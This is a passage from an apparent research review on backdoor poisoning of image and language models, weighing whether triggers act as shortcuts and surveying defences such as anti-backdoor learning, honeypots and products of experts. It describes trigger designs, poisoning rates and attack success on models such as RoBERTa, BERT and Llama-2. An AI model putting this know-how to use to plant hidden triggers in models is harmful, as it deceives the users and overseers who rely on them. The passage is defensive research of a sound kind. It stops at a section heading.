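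Clean-label attacks are also much weaker. The one in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* mostly failed until the researchers distorted the images that carried the trigger. The results in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) allow a side-by-side comparison. The researchers trained networks on eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and measured how often each network gave the true label after they added the trigger to the test images. Accuracy on clean images was about 87%. An attack that always worked would reduce it to about 10%, because a tenth of the images belong to the target class.

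At a poisoning rate of 5%, two dirty-label attacks reduced accuracy to 10.7% and 12.9%. A clean-label attack reduced it to 41.9% with adversarially distorted images, and another reduced it to 71.7% without the distortion. Doubling the poisoning rate of this last attack reduced accuracy only to 52.1%. The comparison is rough because the attacks may differ in more than their labels, but it suggests that dirty-label attacks, which people usually have in mind when they call triggers shortcuts, owe much of their strength to the contradictory labels. The benefit of distorting the images does fit the shortcut account, because distortion makes the core feature harder to use while leaving the trigger as easy to use as before.

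### Coverage

Both kinds of attack put the trigger on only a small part of the training set. An availability attack instead adds a faint perturbation to every training image as an easy cue, so that a network trained on the images will fail on ordinary ones. One purpose is to stop companies from training face recognition on people's photographs without permission.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, investigated why these attacks work. They trained a linear model to classify the perturbations from several published attacks without the images. Its training accuracy was 91.5% on one set and 100% on the others, compared with 49.9% on the CIFAR-10 images themselves. The perturbations were therefore very simple features, although the attacks' designers had not set out to make them simple.

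To find out whether simplicity was enough, Yu and colleagues made perturbations without optimization and without using the images. They assigned each class a random corner of a high-dimensional cube and scattered points around it. They turned each coordinate of a point into a square block of pixels and scaled the result down until it was invisible. Making the perturbations for all of CIFAR-10 took less than three seconds, compared with about an hour for earlier methods. A ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images scored 13.5% on ordinary test images, down from 94.7%. The blocks were necessary because training included random cropping and flipping. Without them, the network still did well on ordinary images.

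This directly demonstrates the first premise, that networks learn easy cues over harder ones. The labels were correct and the object was still there to learn from, but the network used the perturbation, which was too faint for a person to see. A cue can therefore be easy to learn without being large or conspicuous.

The result changed when some images were left unperturbed. With perturbations on 90% of the images, test accuracy was 85.7%, slightly better than the 82.6% that a network reached by training on the unperturbed 10% alone. With perturbations on half, the figures were 92.9% and 92.4%. The network learned almost nothing about the objects from the perturbed images, but they did little harm, since it still had to learn the core features to classify the rest.

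Adding the cue to some images in every class has a very different effect from adding it to every image in one class. When Yu and colleagues perturbed every image of a single class and left the other nine classes unchanged, accuracy was 2.7% on that class, well below chance, and 94.7% on the others. Every training image of the perturbed class had contained the cue, so the network was never trained to give that label to an image without it.

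These results explain how a backdoored network keeps its clean accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 example, 91% of the "bird" class and all images in the other classes have no square, so the network needs the core features to classify them. It still needs them when the poisoning rate is high. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Deconfounded Representation Learning*, poisoned CIFAR-10 at rates from 1% to 50%. With a BadNets trigger, the ASR was 100% throughout, while clean accuracy fell from 85.7% to 79.5%. At the 50% rate, half the training images had a trigger and the attacker's label, but the network still had to recognize objects to classify the other half.

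Low coverage, meaning that the cue appears in few training examples, is part of what distinguishes a backdoor from most natural shortcuts. Such a cue can only add a conditional rule to what the network learns, and the rule has no visible effect until someone supplies the trigger. Natural shortcuts mostly have high coverage, since every photograph of a bird has some kind of background. When a cue covers whole classes, it can replace the core features, and the network then fails as soon as the cue is missing.

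### Whether a trigger can be told from a natural feature

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that, without assumptions about the data, a defender cannot distinguish a trigger from a feature the data already had.

In their first example, they created a backdoor by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the network more likely to answer "cat". A cat in a hat is unusual but believable, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag it. Their second example involves no tampering with the data. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet will often answer "tennis ball" if someone adds a small tennis ball to a picture of another object. They also cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which adding antlers to other animals made networks more likely to answer "deer".

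The argument behind the examples starts from robust statistics, the study of how to learn from partly corrupted data. Its methods can find corrupted points because they make specific assumptions about the clean ones, for instance that their distribution is close to normal. Nobody has a comparable description of clean photographs. A defender sees only that a pattern is rare and goes with a particular label, which is also true of many useful features. Every defence must therefore make assumptions, stated or not, about the clean data or the attack.

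The three examples support this conclusion, but not all of them support the claim that triggers are shortcuts. A tennis ball is the core feature of the class "tennis ball", and a picture with one added does contain a tennis ball. Antlers are likewise part of a deer, so only the hats are a spurious cue in the strict sense. Together, the examples show that a trigger can act like any other strong feature, spurious or not.

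The argument is also most convincing for clean-label triggers such as the hats. A dirty-label attack leaves images with plainly wrong labels, which anyone who can recognize the objects will notice. Recognizing objects is itself knowledge about the data, so this doesn't contradict the argument, but it does mean that a fairly mild assumption separates a dirty-label trigger from most natural features. Khaddaj and colleagues discuss an existing defence of this type, which assumes that poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean ones, and point out that clean-label attacks can get around it.

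### The strength of a feature

Since some assumption is unavoidable, Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature as a yes-or-no property of the input, and its support as the set of training examples that have it. Let g(k) be the average output of a network on an example with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples with the feature. The output here is a margin, which measures how strongly the network favours the example's assigned label over the alternatives. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

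s(k) = g(k+1) − g(k)

If the average margin is 1.00 after training on 250 images with a square and 1.02 after training on 251, the strength at 250 is 0.02.

To measure this, they put a small red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, gave those images a single target label, and trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied by chance. For each image, they took the networks that had not trained on it, grouped them by how many poisoned images they had trained on, and averaged the outputs within each group. The margins on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in training, while the margins on clean images stayed flat. The rule about the square grew stronger without disturbing the rest of what the networks had learned, as one would expect if the rule were an exception.

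A random half of the data nearly always contains between about 215 and 285 of the 500 poisoned images, so the experiment covers only that range. The trigger's strength can be quite different outside it. In one dirty-label attack with a 5% poisoning rate, the strength was essentially zero because the networks had already learned the trigger so well that further examples made no difference. It reappeared when the researchers trained each network on 30% of the data instead of half.

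They justify the assumption by arguing that a successful attack needs g to be low with no poisoned examples and high with all of them, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. They built a detection algorithm on this idea, but it has two weaknesses as support for the shortcut account. First, strength describes how trained networks behave, so calling a trigger strong describes the attack's success without explaining it. Second, strength does not distinguish spurious cues from core features. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since one more picture of it quickly improves accuracy on that breed, and sky and grass as examples of weak ones. Sky and grass are typical backgrounds, the usual source of natural shortcuts, so by this measure a trigger has more in common with the rare breed than with those shortcuts.

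### Backdoors that nobody planted

Networks trained on clean data also respond to trigger-like patterns. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, call these natural backdoors. By their definition, a model has a backdoor if some fixed way of transforming inputs makes it give a chosen wrong label to most of them, while a person would still classify them correctly. It does not matter whether anyone planted the backdoor. (Wenger and colleagues use the same term differently, for an ordinary object that becomes a trigger once someone has changed the labels.)

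Tao and colleagues search for such patterns in a finished network. For a patch, the altered image is

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · δ

where x is the original image, δ is the pattern, and m is a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces. The search adjusts m and δ to push the network towards the target label while keeping the patch small. In one standard ImageNet network, it found a patch covering 0.9% of the picture that sent 93.8% of the 50,000 validation images to a single class. In 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the best patches had an average ASR of 88.3%. Across 56 models of various kinds, the researchers found 315 natural backdoors and at least one in every model.

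The main cause seems to be the training data. Patterns built to fool three CIFAR-10 networks also worked on networks with other architectures, mostly with an attack success rate above 70%. Tao and colleagues suspect that all these networks had learned the same low-level spurious features. If so, natural backdoors are shortcuts in the full sense, and they show that a spurious cue can override the object even when no mislabelled examples have taught the network to favour the cue. *Securing Code Understanding* offers the same explanation for natural backdoors in models of computer code.

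The totals are weaker evidence of shortcut learning than they appear. One type of natural backdoor mixes the input with half an image from another class, and it had an average attack success rate of 99.95% on CIFAR-10. The mixed image contains part of another object, so the network may be responding to core features. A search through millions of possible patterns can also find patches that never occurred in the training data. Their success shows that the network is sensitive to them, but not that it relies on anything similar when it classifies ordinary images.

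Planted and natural triggers also behave differently. A defence called STRIP lays clean pictures over a suspicious input and checks whether the network's answer changes. A planted trigger tends to force its label even on the blended image, which exposes it. STRIP protected only three of 20 ImageNet networks against natural patches that worked on all classes. Tao and colleagues explain that a natural trigger uses features the network has learned from normal images, so it blends with the features of the overlaid pictures. Some planted triggers also have hardly any natural counterpart. A slight warping of the image works well as a planted trigger, but the natural version had an average ASR of only 31.5%. Networks seem to become highly sensitive to warping only if an attacker trains them to be.

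### The causal reading

Zhang, Liu and colleagues describe backdoor attacks with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. X is the image, Y is the label, and B records whether the attacker has poisoned the example. In clean data the image determines the label, X → Y. The attacker adds a trigger to the image and also changes the label, which creates a second path between the two:

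X ← B → Y

A common cause of this kind is called a confounder, and it makes two variables correlate in addition to any effect one has on the other. A network trained on the poisoned data fits the combined correlation and cannot separate the part due to the confounder from the part due to the effect.

Many machine learning papers call the spurious cue itself a "confounder", but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping the word for its causal meaning. In that sense, the confounder in this graph is the attack, and the trigger is only a part of X. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* describes the trigger as the confounder, which obscures this distinction.

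The textbook way to remove confounding is to estimate the effect of X separately for each value of B and then average:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_B P(Y | X, B) P(B)

Here do(X) means setting the image from outside, regardless of what would normally have produced it. The method is called the backdoor adjustment, but the name is unrelated to backdoor attacks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues note that a defender cannot use the adjustment because the defender does not know which images the attacker poisoned.

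Even that knowledge would not be enough. For a picture of a cat with a square in the corner, the formula needs the probability of each label when B = 0. No clean training image has a square, so the defender cannot estimate these probabilities from the data and has to assume in advance that the square would make no difference to the label. The graph also fits only dirty-label attacks. In a clean-label attack, the attacker picks images because of their labels and never changes those labels, so the arrow between B and Y would have to point the other way.

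The graph is useful mainly because it traces the false correlation to the way the data was produced. It does not imply that the trigger is easy to learn, so the defence that Zhang, Liu and colleagues derive from it has to assume this separately. They first train one network for only a few passes through the data, expecting it to learn the trigger and little else. They then train a second network, penalising any information that its internal representation shares with the first one's and giving more weight to the examples that the first network gets wrong. On CIFAR-10 this reduced the average ASR of six attacks from 99.7% to 1.6%, with a clean accuracy of 87.0%. The defence was weaker against warping and, on traffic signs, against a clean-label attack that used a faint wave pattern. Zhang, Liu and colleagues suspect that these triggers were harder for the first network to learn.

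Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, tested the defence where the extra assumption is doubtful. They started from a network that had already learned general visual features and trained only its last few layers on poisoned photographs of traffic signs. As they trained the defence's first network for longer, the ASR of a BadNets attack fell from 96.4% to 77.5%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 79.2% to 61.5%. The first network had evidently learned core features along with the trigger, and the penalty suppressed both. In this setting, networks learned BadNets images about as fast as clean ones, and learned images with a faint pattern blended over the whole picture more slowly. How easy the trigger is to learn relative to the core features can explain why the defence succeeds when the whole network is trained and fails when only the last layers are. The causal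 graph cannot explain this, because it is the same in both cases.

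## Whether networks learn the trigger before or after the task

If a trigger is an easy cue, a network should learn it early in training, before it can recognise most of the objects. Researchers can test this because they know which training examples they poisoned. Networks that start from random weights usually do learn the trigger first. Some networks that start from weights trained on other data learn the task first, so how easy a trigger is to learn may depend on the starting weights as well as the trigger.

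### Networks that learn the trigger first

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, made nine versions of CIFAR-10, each with 10% of the images poisoned by a different attack. They trained a WideResNet-16-1, a small 16-layer convolutional network, from random weights on each version and plotted the average loss on poisoned and on clean training images over the epochs (passes through the training set).

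For all nine attacks, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs. For six, the loss on poisoned images was close to zero after two epochs. Of the three slower attacks, one adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image and two target the network's internal features. With a BadNets trigger, the loss on poisoned images also fell faster as the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 5% and 10%.

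Li and colleagues conclude that the backdoor task is much easier than the original task, and that networks learn stronger attacks faster. The second claim has weaker support, because two of the three slowly learned attacks still ended with an attack success rate above 99%, about the same as the fast ones.

A network can also begin to lower the loss on poisoned images without using the trigger, because those images all have the same label. Suppose 5,000 images from the other nine classes receive the target label. That label then makes up 20% of the training set, and each of the others about 9%. A network that had learned only these frequencies would have a loss of 1.61 on a poisoned image and an average loss of 2.33 on clean ones. Learning the frequencies can therefore give poisoned images a lower loss early in training, but it cannot bring that loss near zero.

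Loss on training images is in any case an indirect measure of a backdoor, which has to work on new inputs. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Orthogonality and Linearity of Backdoor Attacks*, tracked the ASR instead. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with 13 attacks. After ten epochs the ASR was already between 93% and 100%, while clean accuracy was between 68% and 82%. Clean accuracy took much longer to reach its final level of 90% to 94%. (Their threat model lets the attacker control the training procedure as well as the data, so some of the speed may not come from the trigger.)

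They describe this as learning two tasks in succession, and they ask why the second does not erase the first. Let θ_b be the network's parameters once it has learned the backdoor, and θ_c its parameters once it has also learned the task. For a triggered input x, the output after the second stage is approximately

f(x, θ_c) ≈ f(x, θ_b) + ∇f(x, θ_b) · (θ_c − θ_b)

The gradient ∇f is the direction of parameter change that most affects the output on x. If learning the task moves the parameters at right angles to this gradient, the last term is zero and the network still gives the target label. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues measured the angle between the average gradients on poisoned and clean images. For BadNets, it was 72 degrees at epoch 10 and 79 degrees at epoch 100. They also trained a network on poisoned data for ten epochs and then on clean data alone for another hundred, and the ASR was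 still 100%.

The 90-degree angle helps explain why a backdoor lasts, but not why the network learns it early. One attack, which uses a combination of ordinary image features as its trigger, already had an attack success rate of 93% at epoch 10, when its angle was only 40 degrees.

Many defences depend on the network learning the trigger before the task, including the one that Li and colleagues based on their loss curves. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) still lists the faster fall in loss on poisoned examples as one of the key insights behind defences that act during training.

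### Networks that learn the task first

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models*, found the opposite order in text. They started with RoBERTa-base, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English from a large body of text, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to classify sentences from film reviews in the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative. The trigger was a meaningless word inserted into the sentence.

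They recorded clean accuracy and the attack success rate (ASR) at regular intervals. Both ended high, but clean accuracy rose first. In this run they kept RoBERTa's weights fixed and trained only added parameters, which might have affected the order. But the model also learned the task first when they fine-tuned all the weights with an inserted sentence as the trigger. After one epoch, clean accuracy was 90.8% and the ASR was 35.2%. After ten epochs, the ASR was 99.9%.

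They also plotted the model's internal features for positive sentences, negative sentences, and the same negative sentences with a trigger word added. Early in training, the positive and negative sentences had separated, but the triggered sentences still lay among the negative ones. Later, the triggered sentences formed four separate clusters, one for each trigger word.

Zhu and colleagues divide training into two stages. In the "moderate-fitting" stage, the model mainly learns the major features, which most of the training examples share. In the "overfitting" stage, it also learns the subsidiary features of the poisoned minority. The name "overfitting" is a little misleading, since it usually means learning something that does not carry over to new data, but the learned trigger also works on new data.

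On this account, the network learns the trigger late because the trigger is rare. To see whether the same thing happens without a trigger, the researchers mixed all 6,920 training sentences from SST-2 with 464 examples from AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic. The model therefore had to learn two unrelated tasks, with only 6% of the data coming from the news task. Cutting training short hurt the news task more than the SST-2 task, just as it had hurt the trigger more than the main task.

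The design shows that rarity can delay learning, but it does not separate rarity from other possible causes. Sorting news by topic may take more training than judging whether a review is positive, and 464 examples give a model less to learn from. Rarity also cannot explain why the image experiments came out differently, because the poisoned images in Li and colleagues' training sets were a minority too, and the network learned them first.

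Zhu and colleagues noticed the conflict and tested it by fine-tuning VGG16, a convolutional network pretrained on ImageNet, on poisoned CIFAR-10. With a patch trigger and a low learning rate (0.0005), the network had high clean accuracy but a low attack success rate for the first few epochs. The attack success rate did not lag behind clean accuracy when the trigger was a pattern blended over the whole image.

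They suggest that the original task was easier because training on ImageNet had already taught the network to extract normal features. They add that Li and colleagues did not use a low learning rate. Their experiment differs from the earlier one in both respects, so it cannot show which difference delayed the patch.

### A comparison within one study

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues plotted loss curves and found that in networks trained from scratch, the loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones, for both a BadNets patch and a blended pattern. When they trained only the last few layers on top of a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into features, the loss no longer fell faster on poisoned images for either trigger. These networks learned both poisoned and clean images faster than the networks trained from scratch did.

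They also used encoders that an attacker had already backdoored with the same trigger. The loss on poisoned images again fell faster than the loss on clean ones, though only in the first epochs.

The results so far line up as follows:

| Study | Starting point | Trigger | Measure | Learned first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Random weights | Nine attacks on images | Training loss | Trigger |
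| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues | Random weights | 13 attacks on images | ASR | Trigger |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pretrained RoBERTa | Inserted word | ASR | Task |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pretrained VGG16, low learning rate | Patch | ASR | Task |
| Zhu and colleagues | Pretrained VGG16, low learning rate | Blended pattern | ASR | Trigger not delayed |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Pretrained encoder | Patch | Training loss | Neither |
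| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Pretrained encoder | Blended pattern | Training loss | Task |
| Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Backdoored encoder | The encoder's own trigger | Training loss | Trigger |

Networks trained from random weights learn the trigger before the task, whether learning is measured by training loss or by attack success rate (ASR). Networks that start from clean pretrained weights do not always learn the trigger first by either measure, so the choice of measure does not explain the reversal.

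### Local and global triggers

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between their two image triggers to how much of the picture each one changes. They argue that a global trigger, such as their blended pattern, is harder to keep out than a local one, such as their patch. This may be true of their VGG16, but it is not a general rule. The wave pattern in Li and colleagues' experiment covered the whole image and was one of the slowest triggers to be learned, although the images that carried it also had correct labels, which could have slowed learning too. The pretrained encoder also learned the blended pattern more slowly than the patch.

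Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, compared several triggers on networks trained from scratch. At different stages of training, they mapped how the network's last hidden layer represented images, with similar representations placed close together. At a poisoning rate of 10%, images with a patch and images with a blended pattern each quickly formed a separate cluster. Slightly warped images stayed mixed with clean ones early on and separated later, even though warping, like blending, affects the whole image. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images were scattered among the clean clusters at first and gradually merged into the target class.

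Whether the network can easily compute a feature that distinguishes triggered images seems to matter more. A warped photograph still looks like an ordinary photograph, and a network needs fairly precise features to detect the distortion. A blended pattern may be easy to detect for a network that can adjust all its layers. When only the last few layers can change, the network must rely on whatever trace of the pattern the encoder already passes on. That could explain why one pretrained network learned the blended pattern slowly and the other did not, but none of these studies tested this.

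The cluster of patch images later split into smaller groups, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the different objects in the images. The order was reversed in RoBERTa, which first arranged the triggered sentences by their content and then separated them by trigger word.

### A race between the trigger and the core features

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) derive when a network should rely on the trigger instead of an image's core feature. They analyse a two-layer convolutional network that separates two classes. Each image consists of patches, one of which contains one of K possible core features. The other patches contain noise, and the attacker replaces one of them with the trigger.

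For each feature, the analysis follows g, the alignment between the feature and the network's weights. Early in training, g grows at a rate proportional to its own square, so most of the time goes into getting started. If the features are at right angles to each other, and constant factors are left out, the time needed to learn one is

T = 1 / (η p s² g₀)

where η is the learning rate, p is the share of training images that contain the feature, s is its strength (the length of its vector), and g₀ is the alignment at the start. With random starting weights, g₀ is itself proportional to s, so the time depends on the cube of the strength.

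Suppose there are 20 core features, each in about 5% of the images. A trigger that is as strong as a core feature and appears on 10% of the images is then learned about twice as fast as the task. A trigger on 1% of the images takes five times as long to learn as the task, unless it is at least 1.7 times as strong as a core feature.

This explains how a network can learn the trigger before the task even when only a minority of images are poisoned. Poisoned images are rare compared with the clean data as a whole, but the trigger looks the same in each one, while the clean examples are spread across many features that the network has to learn separately. In the synthetic experiment with film reviews and news stories, the news stories were the minority and had no such advantage, because they vary as much as the reviews do.

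Li and Liu also trained ResNet-18 networks to tell aeroplanes from birds in 6,000 images from CIFAR-10, and recorded the epoch after which the ASR stayed above 95%. With a patch trigger, this took 3 epochs at a poisoning rate of 10% and 19 epochs at 3%. At 2%, the ASR never settled above 95% in 100 epochs. At 4%, weakening the trigger by making the patch half transparent delayed this point from epoch 4 to epoch 20.

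The poisoning rate strongly affects timing, but other quantities matter too. With 10,000 training images, a rate of 1% was enough, so 100 poisoned images succeeded where 120 had failed in the smaller set. In language models, *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) finds that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can strengthen the poison's effect, though the poison in that study teaches a general trait.

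A difference in poisoning rate is also unlikely to explain why RoBERTa learned the task first. In a version of RoBERTa with tightly restricted capacity, the inserted word's attack success rate was only 14.5% even when 12.5% of SST-2 was poisoned, which is more than Li and colleagues used.

Under the theory, a network might learn the task before the trigger even without pretraining, if the task is easy enough. Li and Liu trained another small network to tell handwritten zeros from fives, again with 6,000 images. The ASR took 13 epochs to settle above 95% at a poisoning rate of 10%, and 24 epochs at 4%. They don't give clean accuracy for each epoch, but zeros and fives look so different that the network could probably tell them apart well before the ASR settled.

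### The learning rate

In the formula above, halving the learning rate η doubles the time the network takes to learn both the trigger and the core features. The kernel formula for very wide networks has the same property. According to both formulas, lowering the learning rate cannot reverse the order, but it can make the order easier to see, since at a high rate a network may learn both the trigger and the core features within the first epoch.

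The experiments that trained networks from random weights are consistent with this, though the evidence is limited. Li and colleagues used an initial learning rate of 0.1 and Liu and colleagues used 0.01, and in both cases the networks learned patch triggers early. VGG16 learned the patch late at a learning rate 20 times lower than 0.01.

Both formulas assume small steps, however. Large steps may overwrite a pretrained network's features, which would leave it closer to a network trained from scratch. If so, a low learning rate favours the task by preserving the effect of pretraining. This would fit the VGG16 result, but testing it would require training the same network from random weights at the same low rate.

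### Easy for which network

The remaining quantity in the formula is g₀, the alignment at the start. Li and Liu assume random weights, so any initial difference in alignment between the trigger and the core features comes only from their strengths. Pretraining changes that. If it has made the weights ten times as well aligned with the core features as with the trigger, a trigger on 10% of the images takes five times as long to learn as the task, rather than half as long. A pretrained language model is far more complicated than a two-layer network, so this example shows only how the order could reverse.

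The results of Zhang, Zhou and colleagues are the best evidence that earlier training can favor either the trigger or the task. Starting from a clean encoder removed the trigger's lead, while starting from an encoder that already contained the trigger restored it for a few epochs. The comparison is imperfect because they trained every layer in the networks that started from scratch but only the last few in the others, and the attacks on the encoder used different triggers. None of these image experiments changes only the starting weights.

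The evidence suggests that how easily a network learns a trigger depends on its starting weights and on the core features the trigger competes with. A network with random weights learns the same kind of patch well before the task, a pretrained encoder learns both at about the same time, and a pretrained VGG16 learns the patch after the task. Li and colleagues call the backdoor the easier task, which is true of the networks they trained but may not be true of a model that has already learned most of what the task requires.

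This is compatible with the shortcut account only if early learning of the trigger is no longer a general prediction. The account also has to explain why a trigger learned after the task still works, as it did in RoBERTa. In a dirty-label attack, the poisoned examples have labels that contradict the task, so their loss is still high after the model has learned it, and the trigger only has to be easier to learn than memorising those examples. In a clean-label attack, the labels are correct, so a model that has learned the task has little loss left to reduce by learning the trigger. Good pretraining should therefore weaken clean-label attacks more than dirty-label ones.

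## What defences that assume an easy trigger show

Many defences against backdoors work only if the trigger is easier to learn than the task, so their successes and failures are evidence about the shortcut account. The evidence is indirect, because a defence usually combines several assumptions and may succeed because of only one of them.

### Unlearning the easiest examples

Li, Koren and colleagues found from loss curves that networks fit poisoned images first, and they used this to build a defence called anti-backdoor learning. The defence assumes that the loss on poisoned examples falls early and that these examples all share one target label. The defender controls the training but has no clean data and does not know which examples carry a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the method has four steps.

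1. Hold the losses near a threshold. For 20 epochs, training minimizes sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is the loss on an example and γ is 0.5. Above the threshold this is ordinary training. Below it the sign flips, and training pushes the loss back up. A loss of 0.5 means that the network gives the label a probability of about 61%. Clean examples hover around that level, but the loss on poisoned ones drops so fast that it ends up well below.
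2. Isolate the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images.
3. Train normally on the whole set for 60 epochs to recover clean accuracy.
4. Unlearn the isolated examples. For the last 20 epochs, training minimizes the average loss on the other examples minus the average loss on the isolated ones.

Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the defence reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 97.7% to 7.7%, while clean accuracy rose slightly, from 83.6% to 84.8%. It was weakest against a blended pattern (16.2% ASR), a trigger that varies from image to image (18.5%) and one made from ordinary image features (29.8%).

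The first step was essential. With the threshold and a BadNets trigger on 10% of the images, every isolated image was poisoned. Without the threshold, only 26% were, because many clean images also have a low loss after 20 epochs of ordinary training. The network does learn the trigger earlier, but the resulting difference in loss does not last long enough to identify the poisoned images by itself.

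The last step tests the second assumption. The 500 isolated images were a tenth of the poisoned ones, and when the researchers deleted them and retrained from scratch, the ASR was still 100%. Unlearning the same 500 reduced it to 3.0%. The network had evidently learned one rule for all the poisoned images, and unlearning a few of them was enough to undo it. Clean accuracy did not fall, whereas it would have fallen by up to ten points if the network had simply stopped predicting the target label.

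Anti-backdoor learning did less well in later tests. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, applied it to a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured an average ASR of 28.2% over ten attacks. The attack whose trigger varies from image to image still had an ASR of 94.2%. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, with the same small network that Li, Koren and colleagues had used, the method lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 70.4%, whereas the original tests had found a loss of less than one point. The method always treats some low-loss examples as poisoned, and in clean data these are just the easiest examples, so it unlearns them.

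### A decoy in the lower layers of a language model

A defence that relies on the trigger being learned first should work less well on pretrained models, because some of them learn the task before the trigger. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Setting the Trap*, use the depth of the layers instead. They froze RoBERTa-base and trained a small classifier on the output of each layer, using film reviews of which 5% were poisoned. One trigger was a meaningless word and the other was a biblical style of writing. The classifiers on layers 0 to 4 recognized the poisoned reviews almost perfectly but were much worse at judging the clean ones. Lower layers mostly represent words, phrases and syntax, which is enough to spot a trigger, while judging a review requires the meaning that appears in higher layers.

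The defence attaches a decoy, which they call a honeypot, to layer 1. The honeypot is a small classifier that trains alongside the main model, and the defender discards it afterwards. Its loss is

(1 − f^q) / q

where f is the probability it gives to the example's label and q is 0.5. Compared with cross-entropy, this multiplies each example's gradient by f^q. An example with a probability of 0.81 gets a weight of 0.9, and one with a probability of 0.04 gets a weight of 0.2, so the honeypot concentrates on whatever it already finds easy. After one epoch of head start, the main model begins training too, but it skips any example on which the honeypot's loss is less than a tenth of the main model's own recent average.

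In RoBERTa-base, all four attacks had an ASR of 100% without a defence. The honeypot reduced this to 6.6% for an inserted word, 7.7% for an inserted sentence, 20.9% for the biblical style and 22.9% for a particular sentence structure, and clean accuracy fell by one or two points at most. Another defence follows from the finding that RoBERTa learns the trigger late, and keeps the model from reaching the later "overfitting" stage of training. It left an ASR of 52% to 61% for every trigger except the inserted word.

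The honeypot's position affected the results as the explanation predicts. With word triggers, the ASR stayed below 10% when Tang and colleagues placed the honeypot on any layer from 0 to 3. The ASR rose when they moved the honeypot to layers 4 to 6, where the features also carry more information about the task. The threshold for skipping examples also mattered. Halving it to 0.05 let through enough poisoned reviews to raise the ASR to 34.6%, and raising it to 0.8 reduced clean accuracy to 67.1%.

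These results help explain how a trigger can be an easy cue even in a model that learns it late. A classifier that uses only the lower layers gets little help from pretraining with the task, and the trigger is much easier for it to learn than the task is.

### A remedy borrowed from natural shortcuts

If triggers are shortcuts, methods designed for natural shortcuts should also work on backdoors. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *From Shortcuts to Triggers*, adapted one of these, the product of experts, which uses a weak auxiliary model to absorb superficial cues. Here the weak model consists of the first few layers of BERT, a language model similar to RoBERTa, and trains together with a full-sized main model. For each example, the weak model gives the labels probabilities b and the main model gives them probabilities p. The training loss applies to the combination

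p̂ = softmax(log p + β log b)

where β sets the influence of the weak model. Only the main model remains in use after training.

The size of the main model's update depends on how far p̂ for the assigned label is from 1. Suppose there are two labels, β is 1, and the main model gives each label a probability of 0.5. If the weak model detects the trigger and gives the target label 0.99, p̂ is also 0.99, leaving an error of 0.01. If the weak model also gives each label 0.5, p̂ and the error are both 0.5. The main model therefore learns about fifty times less from the first example than from the second.

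The plain product of experts was not quite enough for backdoors. With a word trigger in a set of news stories, it reduced the ASR to 1.0%, but it also reduced clean accuracy to 89.8%, compared with 94.5% for a model trained on clean data. Liu and colleagues attribute the loss to the attacker's wrong labels, which natural shortcuts do not usually involve. They tried four standard techniques for learning from noisy labels. One of these, R-Drop, brought clean accuracy back to 94.9% by running each example through the main model twice with different units switched off and penalizing any disagreement. The remedy for natural shortcuts therefore also worked against backdoors, but dirty-label attacks needed an addition because they teach the network an exception to the core feature.

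The combined method is called the denoised product of experts. Its results for BERT on film reviews, with R-Drop, look different once they are set beside a model that never saw a trigger in training:

| Trigger | ASR, no defence | ASR, with defence | Same test, model trained on clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted word | 97.8% | 6.1% | 11.2% |
| Inserted sentence | 99.8% | 12.6% | 21.9% |
| Sentence structure | 95.8% | 23.0% | 25.2% |
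| Mixture of all three | 96.8% | 12.7% | 20.6% |

A model without a backdoor gives the target label to a quarter of the reviews rewritten into the trigger's sentence structure, presumably because the rewriting makes them harder to classify. The 23.0% is therefore not evidence that a backdoor survived. Neither is much of the 29.0% that remained after the honeypot defence was used against the same trigger in a BERT model of the same size. Structural triggers look more resistant to defences than inserted words partly because the test is harder.

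The method also worked on Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model, where it reduced the ASR of the mixture from 91.9% to 16.3%.

### A decoy branch for networks trained from scratch

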